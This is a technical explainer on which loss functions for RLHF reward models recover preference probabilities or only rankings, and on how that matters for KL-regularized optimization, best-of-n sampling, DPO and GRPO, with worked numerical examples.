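# Proper composite and order-preserving losses for reward models

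## From pairwise comparisons to a reward and a policy

A reward model is a function, nearly always a neural network, that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number for how good the response is. Developers fit it to comparisons in which annotators pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. They then use the fitted reward as the training signal for the language model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

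Developers fit a reward model by minimizing a loss, a formula that penalizes each comparison according to how far the rewards disagree with the annotator's choice. Among the many usable losses, proper composite losses recover the probability that annotators prefer one response to another, while order-preserving losses guarantee only the ranking. Whether this difference matters depends on how developers then use the reward.

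A small example illustrates the whole pipeline. The prompt asks the model to explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue. Response A is short and correct, B is correct but full of words a child would not know, and C wrongly says that the sky is blue because it reflects the sea. Before preference training, the language model produces A 20% of the time, B 30% and C 50%. Suppose that 1,000 annotators judge each pair, and 622 choose A over B, 731 choose B over C, and 818 choose A over C.

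### Preference probabilities, reward gaps and link functions

The tallies estimate preference probabilities. The preference probability η(a,b) is the chance that a randomly drawn annotator chooses response a over response b for the same prompt, so η(A,B) is about 0.622 here. Turning such probabilities into rewards takes an assumption about how the two relate. The standard one, in the form that Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give it, is

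η(a,b) = F(r(a) − r(b)).

The difference r(a) − r(b) is the reward gap. F is the link function, an increasing function with F(t) = 1 − F(−t), so a gap of zero gives a probability of 1/2. Terminology varies, and *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) calls F the inverse link. From here on, "link function" means the map from gap to probability.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive the link function F from disagreement among annotators. In their model, each response has a fixed true reward. An annotator adds a personal bias to each response's reward and picks the response with the higher sum. F is then the cumulative distribution function of the difference between the two biases. A standard logistic distribution for that difference gives the Bradley–Terry model, with F(t) = σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)),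 and a standard normal distribution gives the Thurstone model, with F(t) = Φ(t), the normal cumulative distribution function.

| Reward gap | Bradley–Terry, σ | Thurstone, Φ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.691 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.841 |
| 1.5 | 0.818 | 0.933 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.999 |

Reading the table from right to left gives the rewards in the example. Applying the inverse of σ, log(η/(1 − η)), to the three tallies gives gaps of 0.50, 1.00 and 1.50. Setting r(C) to zero then gives r(A) = 1.5 and r(B) = 1. With the normal link, the gaps are 0.31, 0.62 and 0.91, so the ranking is the same but every gap is only about 0.6 times as large. The normal gaps also don't add up exactly, since 0.31 and 0.62 make 0.93, but 1,000 labels per pair are far too few to detect a mismatch of that size. The size of a gap therefore depends on the choice of link, which the data may barely constrain.

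The unit of reward is partly a convention. Sun and colleagues point out that the spread of the noise can be absorbed into the rewards, because doubling both the noise and every reward gap leaves every preference probability unchanged. A reward of 1 means one unit of annotator noise, whatever its size. The inverse link also becomes very steep near certainty. Under Bradley–Terry, moving a probability from 0.50 to 0.51 changes the reward gap by 0.04, while moving it from 0.98 to 0.99 changes the gap by 0.70. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend comparing responses whose rewards are fairly close.

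### The loss

Write y = +1 if the annotator chose a and y = −1 if the annotator chose b. A large class of reward-model losses then has the form

ℓ(y·(r(a) − r(b))),

averaged over the comparisons. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, use this form to treat reward modelling as binary classification, with the pair as the input and the annotator's choice as the label. The argument of ℓ is positive when the rewards rank the pair as the annotator did and negative when they do not.

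The usual log-likelihood corresponds to the logistic loss, ℓ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)), which equals −log σ(z). When y = +1, the loss is −log σ(r(a) − r(b)), the negative log of the probability that Bradley–Terry assigns to the choice of a. When y = −1, the loss is −log σ(r(b) − r(a)), which is the negative log of the probability assigned to the choice of b, since σ(−t) = 1 − σ(t). Summing over the data gives the negative log-likelihood. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that both forms of the loss appear in the RLHF literature.

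For A and B in the example, at a gap of 0.5, each of the 622 annotators who chose A contributes 0.474 to the loss and each of the 378 who chose B contributes 0.974. A wider gap would lower the first number and raise the second. The slope of the average logistic loss with respect to the gap is σ(gap) − η, so the average loss is lowest where the modelled probability σ(gap) equals the observed share η. Another ℓ, such as the hinge loss max(0, 1 − z), can reach its minimum where the two differ.

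The example has more data per response than real preference datasets usually do. Sun and colleagues stress that a response typically appears in a single comparison, so N responses come with about N/2 comparisons. They contrast this with a public leaderboard that compared 130 language models more than 1.7 million times. One label is not enough to estimate a separate reward for each response, so developers add a small output layer to a language model to make it return a single number, and rely on the network to generalize from similar prompts and responses. The statements below about what a loss recovers therefore concern the ideal case of unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network.

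### From the reward to a policy

A policy π is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, which is what a language model amounts to when someone samples from it. The policy that training starts from is the reference policy π_ref. KL-regularized optimization looks for the policy that maximizes

E_π[r(a)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref).

The first term is the expected reward. The second is a penalty for diverging from the reference policy, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(π‖π_ref) = E_π[log(π(a)/π_ref(a))]. The penalty strength β is the increase in expected reward needed to offset one more unit of divergence. Halpern and colleagues write the penalty with 1/β, so a large β in their notation means a weak penalty. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate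 and prevents it from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers.

The problem has an exact solution. Define

q(a) = π_ref(a)·exp(r(a)/β)/Z,

where Z is the sum of π_ref(a)·exp(r(a)/β) over all responses, so that q sums to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(a) = β·log(q(a)/π_ref(a)) + β·log Z. Put this in place of r(a) in the objective, and the terms in π_ref cancel, leaving

β·log Z − β·KL(π‖q).

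The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals q. The best policy is therefore q, so π(a) is proportional to π_ref(a)·exp(r(a)/β).

Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another makes the role of the reward plainer:

π(a)/π(b) = (π_ref(a)/π_ref(b))·exp((r(a) − r(b))/β).

Optimization multiplies the odds between two responses by the exponential of their reward gap divided by β. In the example, the odds of A relative to C start at 0.4 to 1, and the reward gap is 1.5. At β = 1, the odds rise by a factor of 4.5, and the new policy produces A 40.5% of the time, B 36.9% and C 22.6%. At β = 0.5, the factor is 20, and the shares become 59.7%, 32.9% and 7.4%. For a real language model, no one can sum over all possible responses to compute Z, so developers approximate the solution with reinforcement learning.

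Best-of-n sampling uses the reward without further training the policy. It draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. With n = 4 in the example, C is selected only if all four draws are C, which happens 6.3% of the time. A is selected if it is drawn at least once, which happens 59.0% of the time, and B is selected the remaining 34.7%. These probabilities are close to those of the KL-regularized policy at β = 0.5, but the calculation uses only the ranking of the rewards, not their sizes. The method is compute-intensive because every query requires generating n responses.

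One way to judge the result is its win rate, the probability that the kept response beats an ordinary response from the same reference policy. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) notes that the win rate is meaningful without the Bradley–Terry model because it depends only on preference probabilities. In the example, the win rate calculated from the tallies is 64%, counting a comparison between identical responses as half a win.

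### Direct preference optimization and its implicit reward

Some developers never fit a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues observed that the closed-form solution can be inverted, so any policy π is the best policy for the reward β·log(π(a)/π_ref(a)), up to a constant for each prompt. They call this the policy's implicit reward. The constant, β·log Z, is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in the reward gap. Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts the implicit reward into the logistic loss and minimizes that loss by training the policy directly.

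The policy at β = 0.5 preserves the differences between the rewards. Its implicit rewards are 0.55 for A, 0.05 for B and −0.95 for C. Each is 0.95 below the corresponding reward of 1.5, 1 or 0, so the gap is still 0.5 between A and B and 1 between B and C.

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) extends this construction from the logistic loss to a family of convex losses on the implicit reward. The logistic loss gives DPO, the squared loss gives identity preference optimization (IPO), and the hinge loss gives the comparison part of sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC). Tang and colleagues prove that the policy with the lowest possible loss is the KL-regularized optimum for a reward that minimizes the same loss. Training a policy without a separate reward model therefore still requires choosing a loss, and that loss's effect on the reward gaps carries over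 directly to the policy. It is less clear how much this matters in practice. In their experiments, several losses reached similar trade-offs between performance and divergence once β was tuned for each, although the best β differed considerably between losses.

### Four levels of knowing a reward

Comparison data can't determine the reward exactly, however much we collect. Adding 10 to the reward of all three responses leaves the gaps between them the same, so the preference probabilities and labels don't change. This is harmless because, as Rafailov and colleagues prove, two rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt have the same KL-regularized optimum. Often we know even less about the reward, and the table names these degrees of knowledge. In the table, r is the true reward, x is the prompt, and the last column lists rewards for A, B and C that count as equivalent to 1.5,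 1 and 0.

| Level of knowledge | What may still change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly | nothing | 1.5, 1, 0 |
| Up to a constant per prompt | r + c(x) | 11.5, 11, 10 |
| Up to a constant per prompt and a positive scale | s·r + c(x), with one s > 0 for all prompts | 13, 12, 10 |
| Up to a monotone transformation | h(r), with h strictly increasing | 10, 1, 0 |

If the spread of the annotators' noise is unknown, so is the scale of the rewards. With a fixed β, this scale affects the policy, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, shows that the scale stops mattering if the developer instead fixes the divergence from the reference policy and adjusts β to meet it. Knowing the rewards only up to a monotone transformation leaves much more undetermined, because the transformation can stretch one gap between rewards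 and shrink the next. If annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, and their labels determine only the order, the transformation h can differ for every prompt.

Annotator disagreement helps show how much better one option is than another. If all 1,000 annotators had chosen A over B, B over C and A over C, the ranking would be certain, but the tallies would not show whether A is slightly or much better than B. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove a general version of this for comparisons between sequences of actions. They show that choices with logistic noise reveal the sizes of reward differences in the limit of infinite data, while noiseless choices reveal only the order of the sequences. The result depends heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed form.

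Skalse and colleagues also consider a source of data sufficient for an application if all the rewards that the data cannot distinguish lead to the same result in that application. Sun and colleagues hold that the weakest level is enough for optimizing a language model's responses, since a monotone transformation leaves the better response better. This is true for best-of-n sampling but not for the closed-form policy, which contains the exponential of every reward gap. The choice of loss therefore depends on which of the four levels the loss delivers and which the optimizer requires.

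## Decide how much of the reward the optimizer needs

When Sun and colleagues write that a monotone transformation of the reward "won't affect optimization results", they mean sampling-based optimization, such as best-of-n, and contextual bandits, where a learner picks one action per situation and tries to find the best. In both settings the reward only has to identify the best option, but KL-regularized optimization needs more than that.

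### Picking a winner takes only the order

Suppose a developer replaces the true reward r with g = h(r), where h is strictly increasing. Among any n responses, the one with the highest r also has the highest g, so best-of-n sampling returns the same response with g as with r. The function h can even differ between prompts, because best-of-n sampling only compares responses to the same prompt.

The scale of the reward doesn't affect how far best-of-n moves from the reference policy either. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) bounds the divergence by log n − (n − 1)/n, which depends only on n. For n = 4 the bound is 0.64, and the actual divergence in the blue-sky example is 0.56.

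This invariance affects how to measure a reward model's error. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, object to mean squared error because rescaling the reward changes the error but not which response best-of-n selects. They instead measure how often the learned and true rewards rank two responses from the reference policy differently. They prove that if the two rewards rarely disagree, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is an optimal way to obtain a high win rate. The choice of n matters because drawing more responses gives more chances of finding one that the reward model overrates.

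Sriraman and Block also prove that the guarantee covers the win rate but not the expected true reward. Suppose 1% of the reference policy's responses are disastrous, with a true reward of −1,000, and the rest have true rewards between 0 and 1. Suppose also that the learned reward ranks the disastrous responses highest and orders the rest correctly. The true and learned rewards then disagree on only about 2% of pairs. Best-of-4 returns a disastrous response 3.9% of the time, which lowers the win rate by at most four percentage points but the expected true reward by about 39.

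### KL-regularized optimization needs the gaps

The closed-form policy, π(a) ∝ π_ref(a)·exp(r(a)/β), shows exactly which changes to the reward are harmless. Suppose that optimizing g with penalty strength β′ gives the same policy as optimizing r with β. Dividing both formulas by π_ref(a) and taking logarithms gives

g(a)/β′ = r(a)/β + a constant for the prompt.

So g must equal (β′/β)·r plus a constant that can depend on the prompt. If β is fixed, g can differ from r only by that constant. If the developer can adjust β, g can also differ by a positive factor, which must be the same for every prompt because all prompts share one β.

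Changing β rescales every reward gap by the same factor, so it cannot undo a curved transformation, which stretches some gaps more than others. This problem arises only with three or more responses to a prompt, or with several prompts. Two responses to a single prompt have just one gap, which rescaling can always correct.

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how much an order-preserving transformation can change the result of optimization. Annotators prefer one response to a fixed comparison response 99% of the time, and another response 99.9% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, the two responses' rewards differ by 2.3, so at β = 1 optimization multiplies the odds of the second response relative to the first by about 10. Wang and colleagues subtract the comparison response's reward from each response's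 reward and apply log σ to the difference. This function is strictly increasing, so it preserves the ranking, but the factor falls from 10 to 1.01. They consider the smaller factor more sensible because a human would hardly notice the difference between the two responses.

Wang and colleagues point out that a curved transformation makes the per-prompt constant matter again. The rewards 0, 1 and 3 fit comparison data exactly as well as 10, 11 and 13. Applying log σ leaves gaps of 0.38 and 0.26 in the first set but gaps below 0.0001 in the second, where the resulting policy hardly differs from the reference policy. They avoid this by first subtracting the reward of the comparison response.

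Soft best-of-n sampling falls between the two methods. It draws n responses and picks one with probability proportional to exp(r/λ), where λ is a temperature, so at any positive temperature the choice depends on the gaps between rewards. As λ goes to zero, it becomes ordinary best-of-n. According to *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), the result approaches the KL-regularized policy as n grows, with a remaining divergence proportional to 1/n.

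### The right order guarantees some improvement

KL-regularized optimization can still improve a policy when the reward only preserves the order of responses. Nishimori and colleagues call a reward g rank-preserving if it ranks response a above response b whenever the true reward r does. They prove that optimizing any such g yields a policy with a higher expected true reward than the reference policy. The theorem assumes that at least two responses differ in true reward and that the reference policy gives every response a positive probability.

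The proof needs one new quantity. Let π_g be the optimal policy for g, and let

w(a) = π_g(a)/π_ref(a) = exp(g(a)/β)/Z_g

be the factor by which optimization multiplies the probability of response a, where Z_g is the average of exp(g/β) under the reference policy. Since the new probabilities sum to one, the average of w under the reference policy is 1. The gain in expected true reward is then a covariance:

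E_{π_g}[r] − E_{π_ref}[r] = E_{π_ref}[r·w] − E_{π_ref}[r]·E_{π_ref}[w] = Cov(r, w).

To find its sign, draw two responses a and b independently from the reference policy. The covariance equals half the average of

(r(a) − r(b))·(w(a) − w(b)).

If r(a) is larger than r(b), then g(a) is larger than g(b), so w(a) is larger than w(b) and both factors are positive. If r(a) is smaller, both factors are negative, and if the true rewards are equal, the product is zero. The product is therefore never negative, and it is positive for the pair of responses that differ in true reward, so the covariance must be positive.

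Nishimori and colleagues use the covariance proof for methods like DPO that train the policy directly. For a separately fitted reward, they use a longer argument in which they group the responses by true reward and track which groups gain probability. The covariance proof works in both cases because w always increases with the reward.

The theorem doesn't bound the size of the gain. Take three responses that the reference policy produces equally often, with true rewards of 0, 1 and 3. The reference policy's expected true reward is 1.33. Learned rewards of 0, 0.001 and 0.002 put the responses in the right order, but optimizing them at β = 1 raises the expected true reward by only 0.001.

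The theorem also doesn't cover the penalty. Suppose the true rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.3 and the learned ones are 0, 10 and 30. At β = 1, the optimized policy almost always gives the best response, and the expected true reward rises from 0.13 to 0.30. But the divergence is 1.10, so the developer's true objective, expected true reward minus β times the divergence, falls from 0.13 under the reference policy to −0.80.

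### What a distorted reward costs

The exact cost follows from the derivation of the closed-form policy. Write J(π) for the true objective, E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref), and π* for the policy that maximizes it. For every policy π, the objective equals β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*). At π = π* the second term is zero, so

J(π*) − J(π_g) = β·KL(π_g‖π*).

The shortfall in the true objective is β times the divergence of the learned policy from the optimal one. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) states the underlying identity in the same lemma as the closed-form solution. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) proves that the identity also holds on average over prompts.

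In this example, a curved transformation changes the rewards of the three responses above from their true values of 0, 1 and 3 to learned values of 0, 2.9 and 3. The order is still right, but the middle response now looks almost as good as the best. The table compares the resulting policies, and its last column gives the true objective at β = 1.

| Policy | Worst | Middle | Best | Expected true reward | Divergence | True objective |
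|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.33 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Optimal for the true reward, β = 1 | 4.2% | 11.4% | 84.4% | 2.65 | 0.57 | 2.07 |
| Optimal for the learned reward, β = 1 | 2.5% | 46.3% | 51.2% | 2.00 | 0.31 | 1.69 |
| Optimal for the true reward, β = 1.54 | 10.0% | 19.2% | 70.7% | 2.31 | 0.31 | 2.01 |
| Best-of-2, either reward | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% | 2.00 | 0.16 | 1.84 |

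The distorted reward lowers the objective from 2.07 to 1.69. The shortfall of 0.38 equals KL(π_g‖π*), as the identity requires, and it comes from the middle response, which π_g produces four times as often as π* does. Part of the difference in expected reward is due to the two policies diverging from the reference policy by different amounts. The fourth row removes that part by using a higher β, at which the true reward produces the same divergence of 0.31. The expected true reward is then 2.31, against 2.00 for the distorted reward. Since the reference policy's expected true reward is 1.33, the distortion loses about a third of the possible gain.

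Best-of-2 gives the same result with the true reward as with the distorted one. It reaches an expected true reward of 2.00 at about half the divergence that KL-regularized optimization of the distorted reward needs. Best-of-2 can therefore be the better method when the reward is order-preserving, even though it is cruder.

Tuning β can recover much of the lost value. With the distorted reward and β = 0.05, the policy gives the best response 88% of the time and the middle one 12%, and its true objective, still with a penalty weight of 1, is 2.03. This may be one reason Tang and colleagues found such small differences between losses after tuning β for each. But the retuned policy has a divergence of 0.73, so a developer with a fixed limit of 0.31 can't use it. Finding the right β also requires a measure of quality other than the distorted reward. And if the distortion curve varied between prompts,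 a single β couldn't correct every distortion.

Optimizing a learned reward with approximately the right gaps causes only a limited loss. Suppose that, after a suitable shift for each prompt, g differs from r by at most ε on every response. Replacing r with the shifted g then changes the objective by at most ε for any policy. Under the shifted g, π_g is at least as good as π*. Switching to r can lower the value of π_g by at most ε and raise that of π* by at most ε, so π_g falls short of π* by at most 2ε under r.

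A sharper bound holds for small errors. Let d be the difference between the shifted g and r. The policies π_t ∝ π*·exp(t·d/β) run from π* at t = 0 to π_g at t = 1, and KL(π_g‖π*) is the integral over this range of t times the variance of d/β under π_t. Since d/β stays within an interval of length 2ε/β, its variance is at most (ε/β)². The divergence is therefore at most ε²/(2β²), and the shortfall, which is β times the divergence, is at most ε²/(2β). Halving ε cuts this bound to a quarter, while halving β doubles it. In the example, the best shift leaves ε = 0.95, so the earlier bound is 1.90 and this one is 0.45. The actual shortfall is 0.38.

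Kallus proves a related bound for a policy whose β the developer adjusts to meet a fixed divergence. This bound is also unaffected by errors of scale. It uses the root-mean-square difference between the learned and true rewards after the best shift for each prompt and the best common scale. If the reference policy's positive probabilities all stay above some minimum, the difference between the learned and optimal policies' probabilities is at most a constant times this error. In the example, the error is 0.79.

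A loss that fixes only the order of the rewards gives no comparable guarantee. A monotone transformation can make the gaps between rewards wrong by any amount, so there is no ε to put into the bounds.

### Order alone cannot rank policies

A developer who compares two versions of a model by their average reward also relies on the gaps between rewards. In the same example, suppose one policy always gives the middle response and another gives the worst and the best response half the time each. Under the true rewards of 0, 1 and 3, the first policy averages 1 and the second averages 1.5, so the second is better. Under the learned rewards of 0, 2.9 and 3, the first averages 2.9 and the second still averages 1.5, so the first looks better even though the learned rewards rank every pair of responses correctly.

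Expected-utility theory explains the reversal. A policy is a lottery over responses. As Skalse and colleagues recall, von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that preferences over lotteries determine a utility function up to a positive scale and an added constant. Any other transformation of the utility function changes the ranking of some pair of lotteries.

Skalse and colleagues point out that practitioners often use reinforcement learning algorithms with no guarantee of finding the best policy, so it may be prudent to use a reward that ranks all policies correctly, even for someone who only wants the best one. Training passes through many imperfect policies, and differences in reward determine the direction of each step.

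Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, shows how. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) explains that GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and normalizes their rewards within the group. It usually subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Training then makes responses with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely. For a group with true rewards of 0, 1 and 3, the normalized values are −1.07, −0.27 and 1.34. With the distorted rewards, they are −1.41, 0.67 and 0.74. The middle response has a below-average true reward, so training should make it less likely, but the distorted reward makes it more likely.

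Because GRPO normalizes rewards, adding a constant to them or multiplying them by a positive scale doesn't change its reward signal, even if the scale differs between prompts. A nonlinear transformation of the rewards can change the signal, even if it preserves their order.

Yamashita and colleagues report an experiment in which two rewards with the same optimum led to very different training. A small policy learned to write FizzBuzz programs, which replace numbers with words according to their divisors, and each program was tested on 60 inputs. Across three versions of the task, GRPO with the share of tests passed as the reward reached a 90% chance of a fully correct program in 7 of 15 runs. No run reached that level with a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. The second reward is a non-decreasing function of the first, but not a strictly increasing one, because it ties all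 partial successes at 0. The experiment is therefore an extreme case of flattened gaps rather than a test of monotone transformations in general. It shows that a reward can give the best response the highest score and still train a policy poorly.

### Changing the objective so that order is enough

KL-regularized optimization can use an order-preserving reward if the developer changes what it maximizes. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) replaces each response's reward with a "calibrated reward", the share of reference responses that it outranks, counting ties as half. A monotone transformation of the original reward doesn't change the calibrated reward, which depends only on which of two responses has the higher reward.

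KL-regularized optimization with the calibrated reward maximizes the policy's win rate against the reference policy minus the usual KL penalty. A response wins if it has the higher reward, by any margin. Balashankar and colleagues note that using the logarithm of the calibrated reward turns the problem into best-of-n distillation, which trains a policy to imitate best-of-n sampling.

In the three-response example, the calibrated rewards are 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6 for both the true and the distorted reward. If the developer optimizes their logarithms at β = 1, the policy's probabilities are proportional to the calibrated rewards, which makes them 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9. This is the same distribution as best-of-2 in the table above.

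Whether this is a solution depends on what the developer wants. A win rate counts a narrow win as much as an overwhelming one. Moving from the worst response to the middle one and moving from the middle one to the best each raise the calibrated reward by 1/3, although the true gains are 1 and 2. A policy that always gives the middle response now ties at 50% with one that mixes the worst and best equally.

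Annotators' disagreement carries information about the size of the gaps between rewards, and a developer who trusts the link function gives that information up by optimizing the win rate. Discarding it is a mistake in an application where a rare disaster matters more than many small improvements. Sriraman and Block see little loss in discarding it, because they doubt that a true numerical reward exists beyond the order if people only ever compare responses. Their argument is a good reason for caution when nobody knows the link function.

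None of the uses of a reward discussed here needs the reward exactly:

| Use of the reward | Changes that make no difference | Level of knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n sampling | any strictly increasing function, which may differ by prompt | up to a monotone transformation |
| KL-regularized optimization of the calibrated reward or its logarithm | any strictly increasing function, which may differ by prompt | up to a monotone transformation |
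| GRPO's normalized rewards | a constant and a positive scale, which may both differ by prompt | up to a constant and a positive scale per prompt |
| KL-regularized optimization with a KL budget | a constant per prompt and one positive scale | up to a constant per prompt and a positive scale |
| Ranking policies by expected reward | a constant per prompt and one positive scale | up to a constant per prompt and a positive scale |
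| KL-regularized optimization with a fixed β | a constant per prompt | up to a constant per prompt |
| Soft best-of-n with a fixed temperature | a constant per prompt | up to a constant per prompt |

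## Choose a loss that recovers preference probabilities

KL-regularized optimization depends on reward gaps, but annotators' choices show only how often they prefer one response to another. To recover a gap, a loss must therefore estimate the preference probability correctly, and the link function that converts this probability into a gap must match the annotators' own.

### Proper losses

Suppose a model predicts the probability p that an annotator chooses response a over response b. A loss on probabilities consists of two penalties: c₁(p) if the annotator chooses a, and c₀(p) if the annotator chooses b. When the true preference probability is η, the expected loss is

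L(η, p) = η·c₁(p) + (1 − η)·c₀(p).

The loss is proper if, for every η, L(η, p) is lowest at p = η, and strictly proper if it is lowest only there.

Squared error, with penalties (1 − p)² and p², is strictly proper because its expected value is (p − η)² + η(1 − η). Absolute error, with penalties 1 − p and p, is not proper. Its expected value, η + p(1 − 2η), is linear in p. For responses A and B in the blue-sky example, where η = 0.622, the best prediction is therefore p = 1, even though 378 of the 1,000 annotators disagreed. Misclassification error, which is 1 if p is on the wrong side of 1/2 and 0 otherwise, is proper but not strictly proper, because every p above 1/2 gives the same expected loss (0.378 in this example).

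All proper losses have the same geometry. For a fixed prediction p, the expected loss is a straight line in η. Let H(η) = L(η, η) be the expected loss of a perfect prediction. If the loss is proper, the line for p touches the curve H at η = p and never goes below it. The line is therefore a tangent, and H is concave:

L(η, p) = H(p) + (η − p)·H′(p).

This is the Savage representation. Conversely, every concave H produces a proper loss, and every strictly concave H produces a strictly proper one. *Proper losses regret at least 1/2-order* (Bao and Takatsu, 2024) gives a rigorous proof for any number of outcomes.

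The avoidable part of the loss, L(η, p) − H(η), is the vertical distance at η between the curve and its tangent at p. This is the Bregman divergence of the convex function −H. For squared error, it is (η − p)². For the log loss, with penalties −log p and −log(1 − p), it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted probabilities. Minimizing either loss moves the predictions towards the true probabilities, but the two losses measure the remaining error differently.

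Reid and Williamson (2010), in *Composite Binary Losses*, describe this difference with a weight function, w(p) = −H″(p). The slope of the expected loss in p is (p − η)·w(p), so the minimum is at p = η for any positive weight. For squared error, the weight is 2 at every p. For the log loss, it is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at p = 0.5 and 101 at p = 0.99. The choice of weight matters only when the model can't fit every pair exactly, because it then determines how the fit trades an error on one pair against an error on another.

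Reid and Williamson also prove that a loss is strictly proper exactly when minimizing it puts the prediction on the correct side of every threshold between 0 and 1. A classification-calibrated loss has to do this only for the threshold 1/2.

A strictly proper loss also lets us bound the error in a probability by the excess loss, which is the loss above its lowest attainable value. Bao and Takatsu prove that no other losses allow such a bound. They also prove that, for a broad class of strictly proper losses, the error cannot shrink faster than the square root of the excess loss. For the log loss, the error is at most the square root of half the excess. An excess of 0.0002 therefore guarantees an error of at most one percentage point, and to halve that limit, the excess must fall to 0.00005.

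### From a score to a probability

A reward model produces a reward gap v = r(a) − r(b), which can be any real number, rather than a probability. A proper composite loss turns v into a probability with an invertible link function and then applies a proper loss to that probability. For example, the logistic loss is the log loss applied to σ(v).

Many losses come simply as a function ℓ(y·v), without any mention of a probability. Reid and Williamson give a test for whether such a loss is a proper composite loss. For a pair with preference probability η, the expected loss is η·ℓ(v) + (1 − η)·ℓ(−v). At the best score its slope, η·ℓ′(v) − (1 − η)·ℓ′(−v), is zero. Solving for η gives

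η = ℓ′(−v)/(ℓ′(−v) + ℓ′(v)).

The right-hand side is the probability implied by the score v. If it rises continuously from 0 to 1 as v increases, each η strictly between 0 and 1 has exactly one best score, and the function from v to the implied probability is the loss's built-in link function. Converting scores with any other link gives wrong probabilities.

For the logistic loss, ℓ′(v) = −σ(−v), so the formula gives σ(v)/(σ(v) + σ(−v)) = σ(v). For the exponential loss, ℓ′(v) = −e^(−v), so it gives e^v/(e^v + e^(−v)) = σ(2v). For the squared loss (1 − v)², ℓ′(v) = −2(1 − v) and ℓ′(−v) = −2(1 + v), so the implied probability is (1 + v)/2 for scores between −1 and 1. The last three columns of the table give the best score for each pair in the blue-sky example if each pair could be fitted separately.

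| Loss | ℓ(z) | Implied probability | A over B, 0.622 | B over C, 0.731 | A over C, 0.818 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−z)) | σ(v) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Exponential | e^(−z) | σ(2v) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Squared | (1 − z)² | (1 + v)/2 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − z) | 1/2 for v between −1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e^z) | 1/2 for every v | infinite | infinite | infinite |

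The hinge loss fails the test because its slope is −1 everywhere below 1 and zero above 1. The implied probability is 1/2 for scores between −1 and 1 and jumps to 1 for scores above 1, so no score corresponds to 0.622. The expected loss reaches its minimum at v = 1 whether η is 0.622 or 0.818, so the two pairs get the same score.

The sigmoid loss has the same slope at v as at −v, which makes the implied probability 1/2 everywhere. Its expected value is η + (1 − 2η)·σ(v). Whenever η is above 1/2, this keeps falling as v grows, so no finite score minimises it. Both losses still favour the likelier winner of a single pair. Label noise can be a reason to give up the probabilities, because Reid and Williamson prove that no convex proper loss is robust to randomly flipped labels.

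A loss can pass the test and still be unsuitable for a reward model. Reid and Williamson consider a smoothed hinge loss, log(1 + e^(α(1 − z)))/α, which has an invertible link. At α = 10, its best scores for the three pairs are 0.96, 1.05 and 1.13. Each score identifies the right probability, but a reward model can't produce all three. Its gaps always add up, so the first two scores would have to sum to the third, and they sum to 2.01.

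### The loss's link and the annotators' link

Two link functions are at work here. Write F for the link that describes how annotators choose, and G for the link built into the loss. The best score for a pair satisfies G(v) = η = F(true gap), so

v = G⁻¹(F(true gap)).

If F and G are the same function, v is the true gap. If they differ only in scale, v is the true gap times a constant. For example, when annotators follow Bradley–Terry, the exponential loss halves every gap. Halving β, or using a KL budget, corrects this completely. If F and G differ in any other way, no single β corrects the mismatch at every gap size.

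A developer who knows the annotators' link F can build it into the loss by applying any strictly proper loss to F(v). For the normal link, the log loss becomes −log Φ(z) and squared error becomes (1 − Φ(z))². The test gives an implied probability of Φ(v) for both losses.

Suppose instead that the annotators follow the normal link, the developer uses the logistic loss, and three responses have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Annotators choose the better of two adjacent responses with probability 0.841 and the best over the worst with probability 0.977. The inverse of σ turns these probabilities into reward gaps of 1.67 and 3.76. But two gaps of 1.67 add up to 3.34, not 3.76, so no single reward function fits all three pairs.

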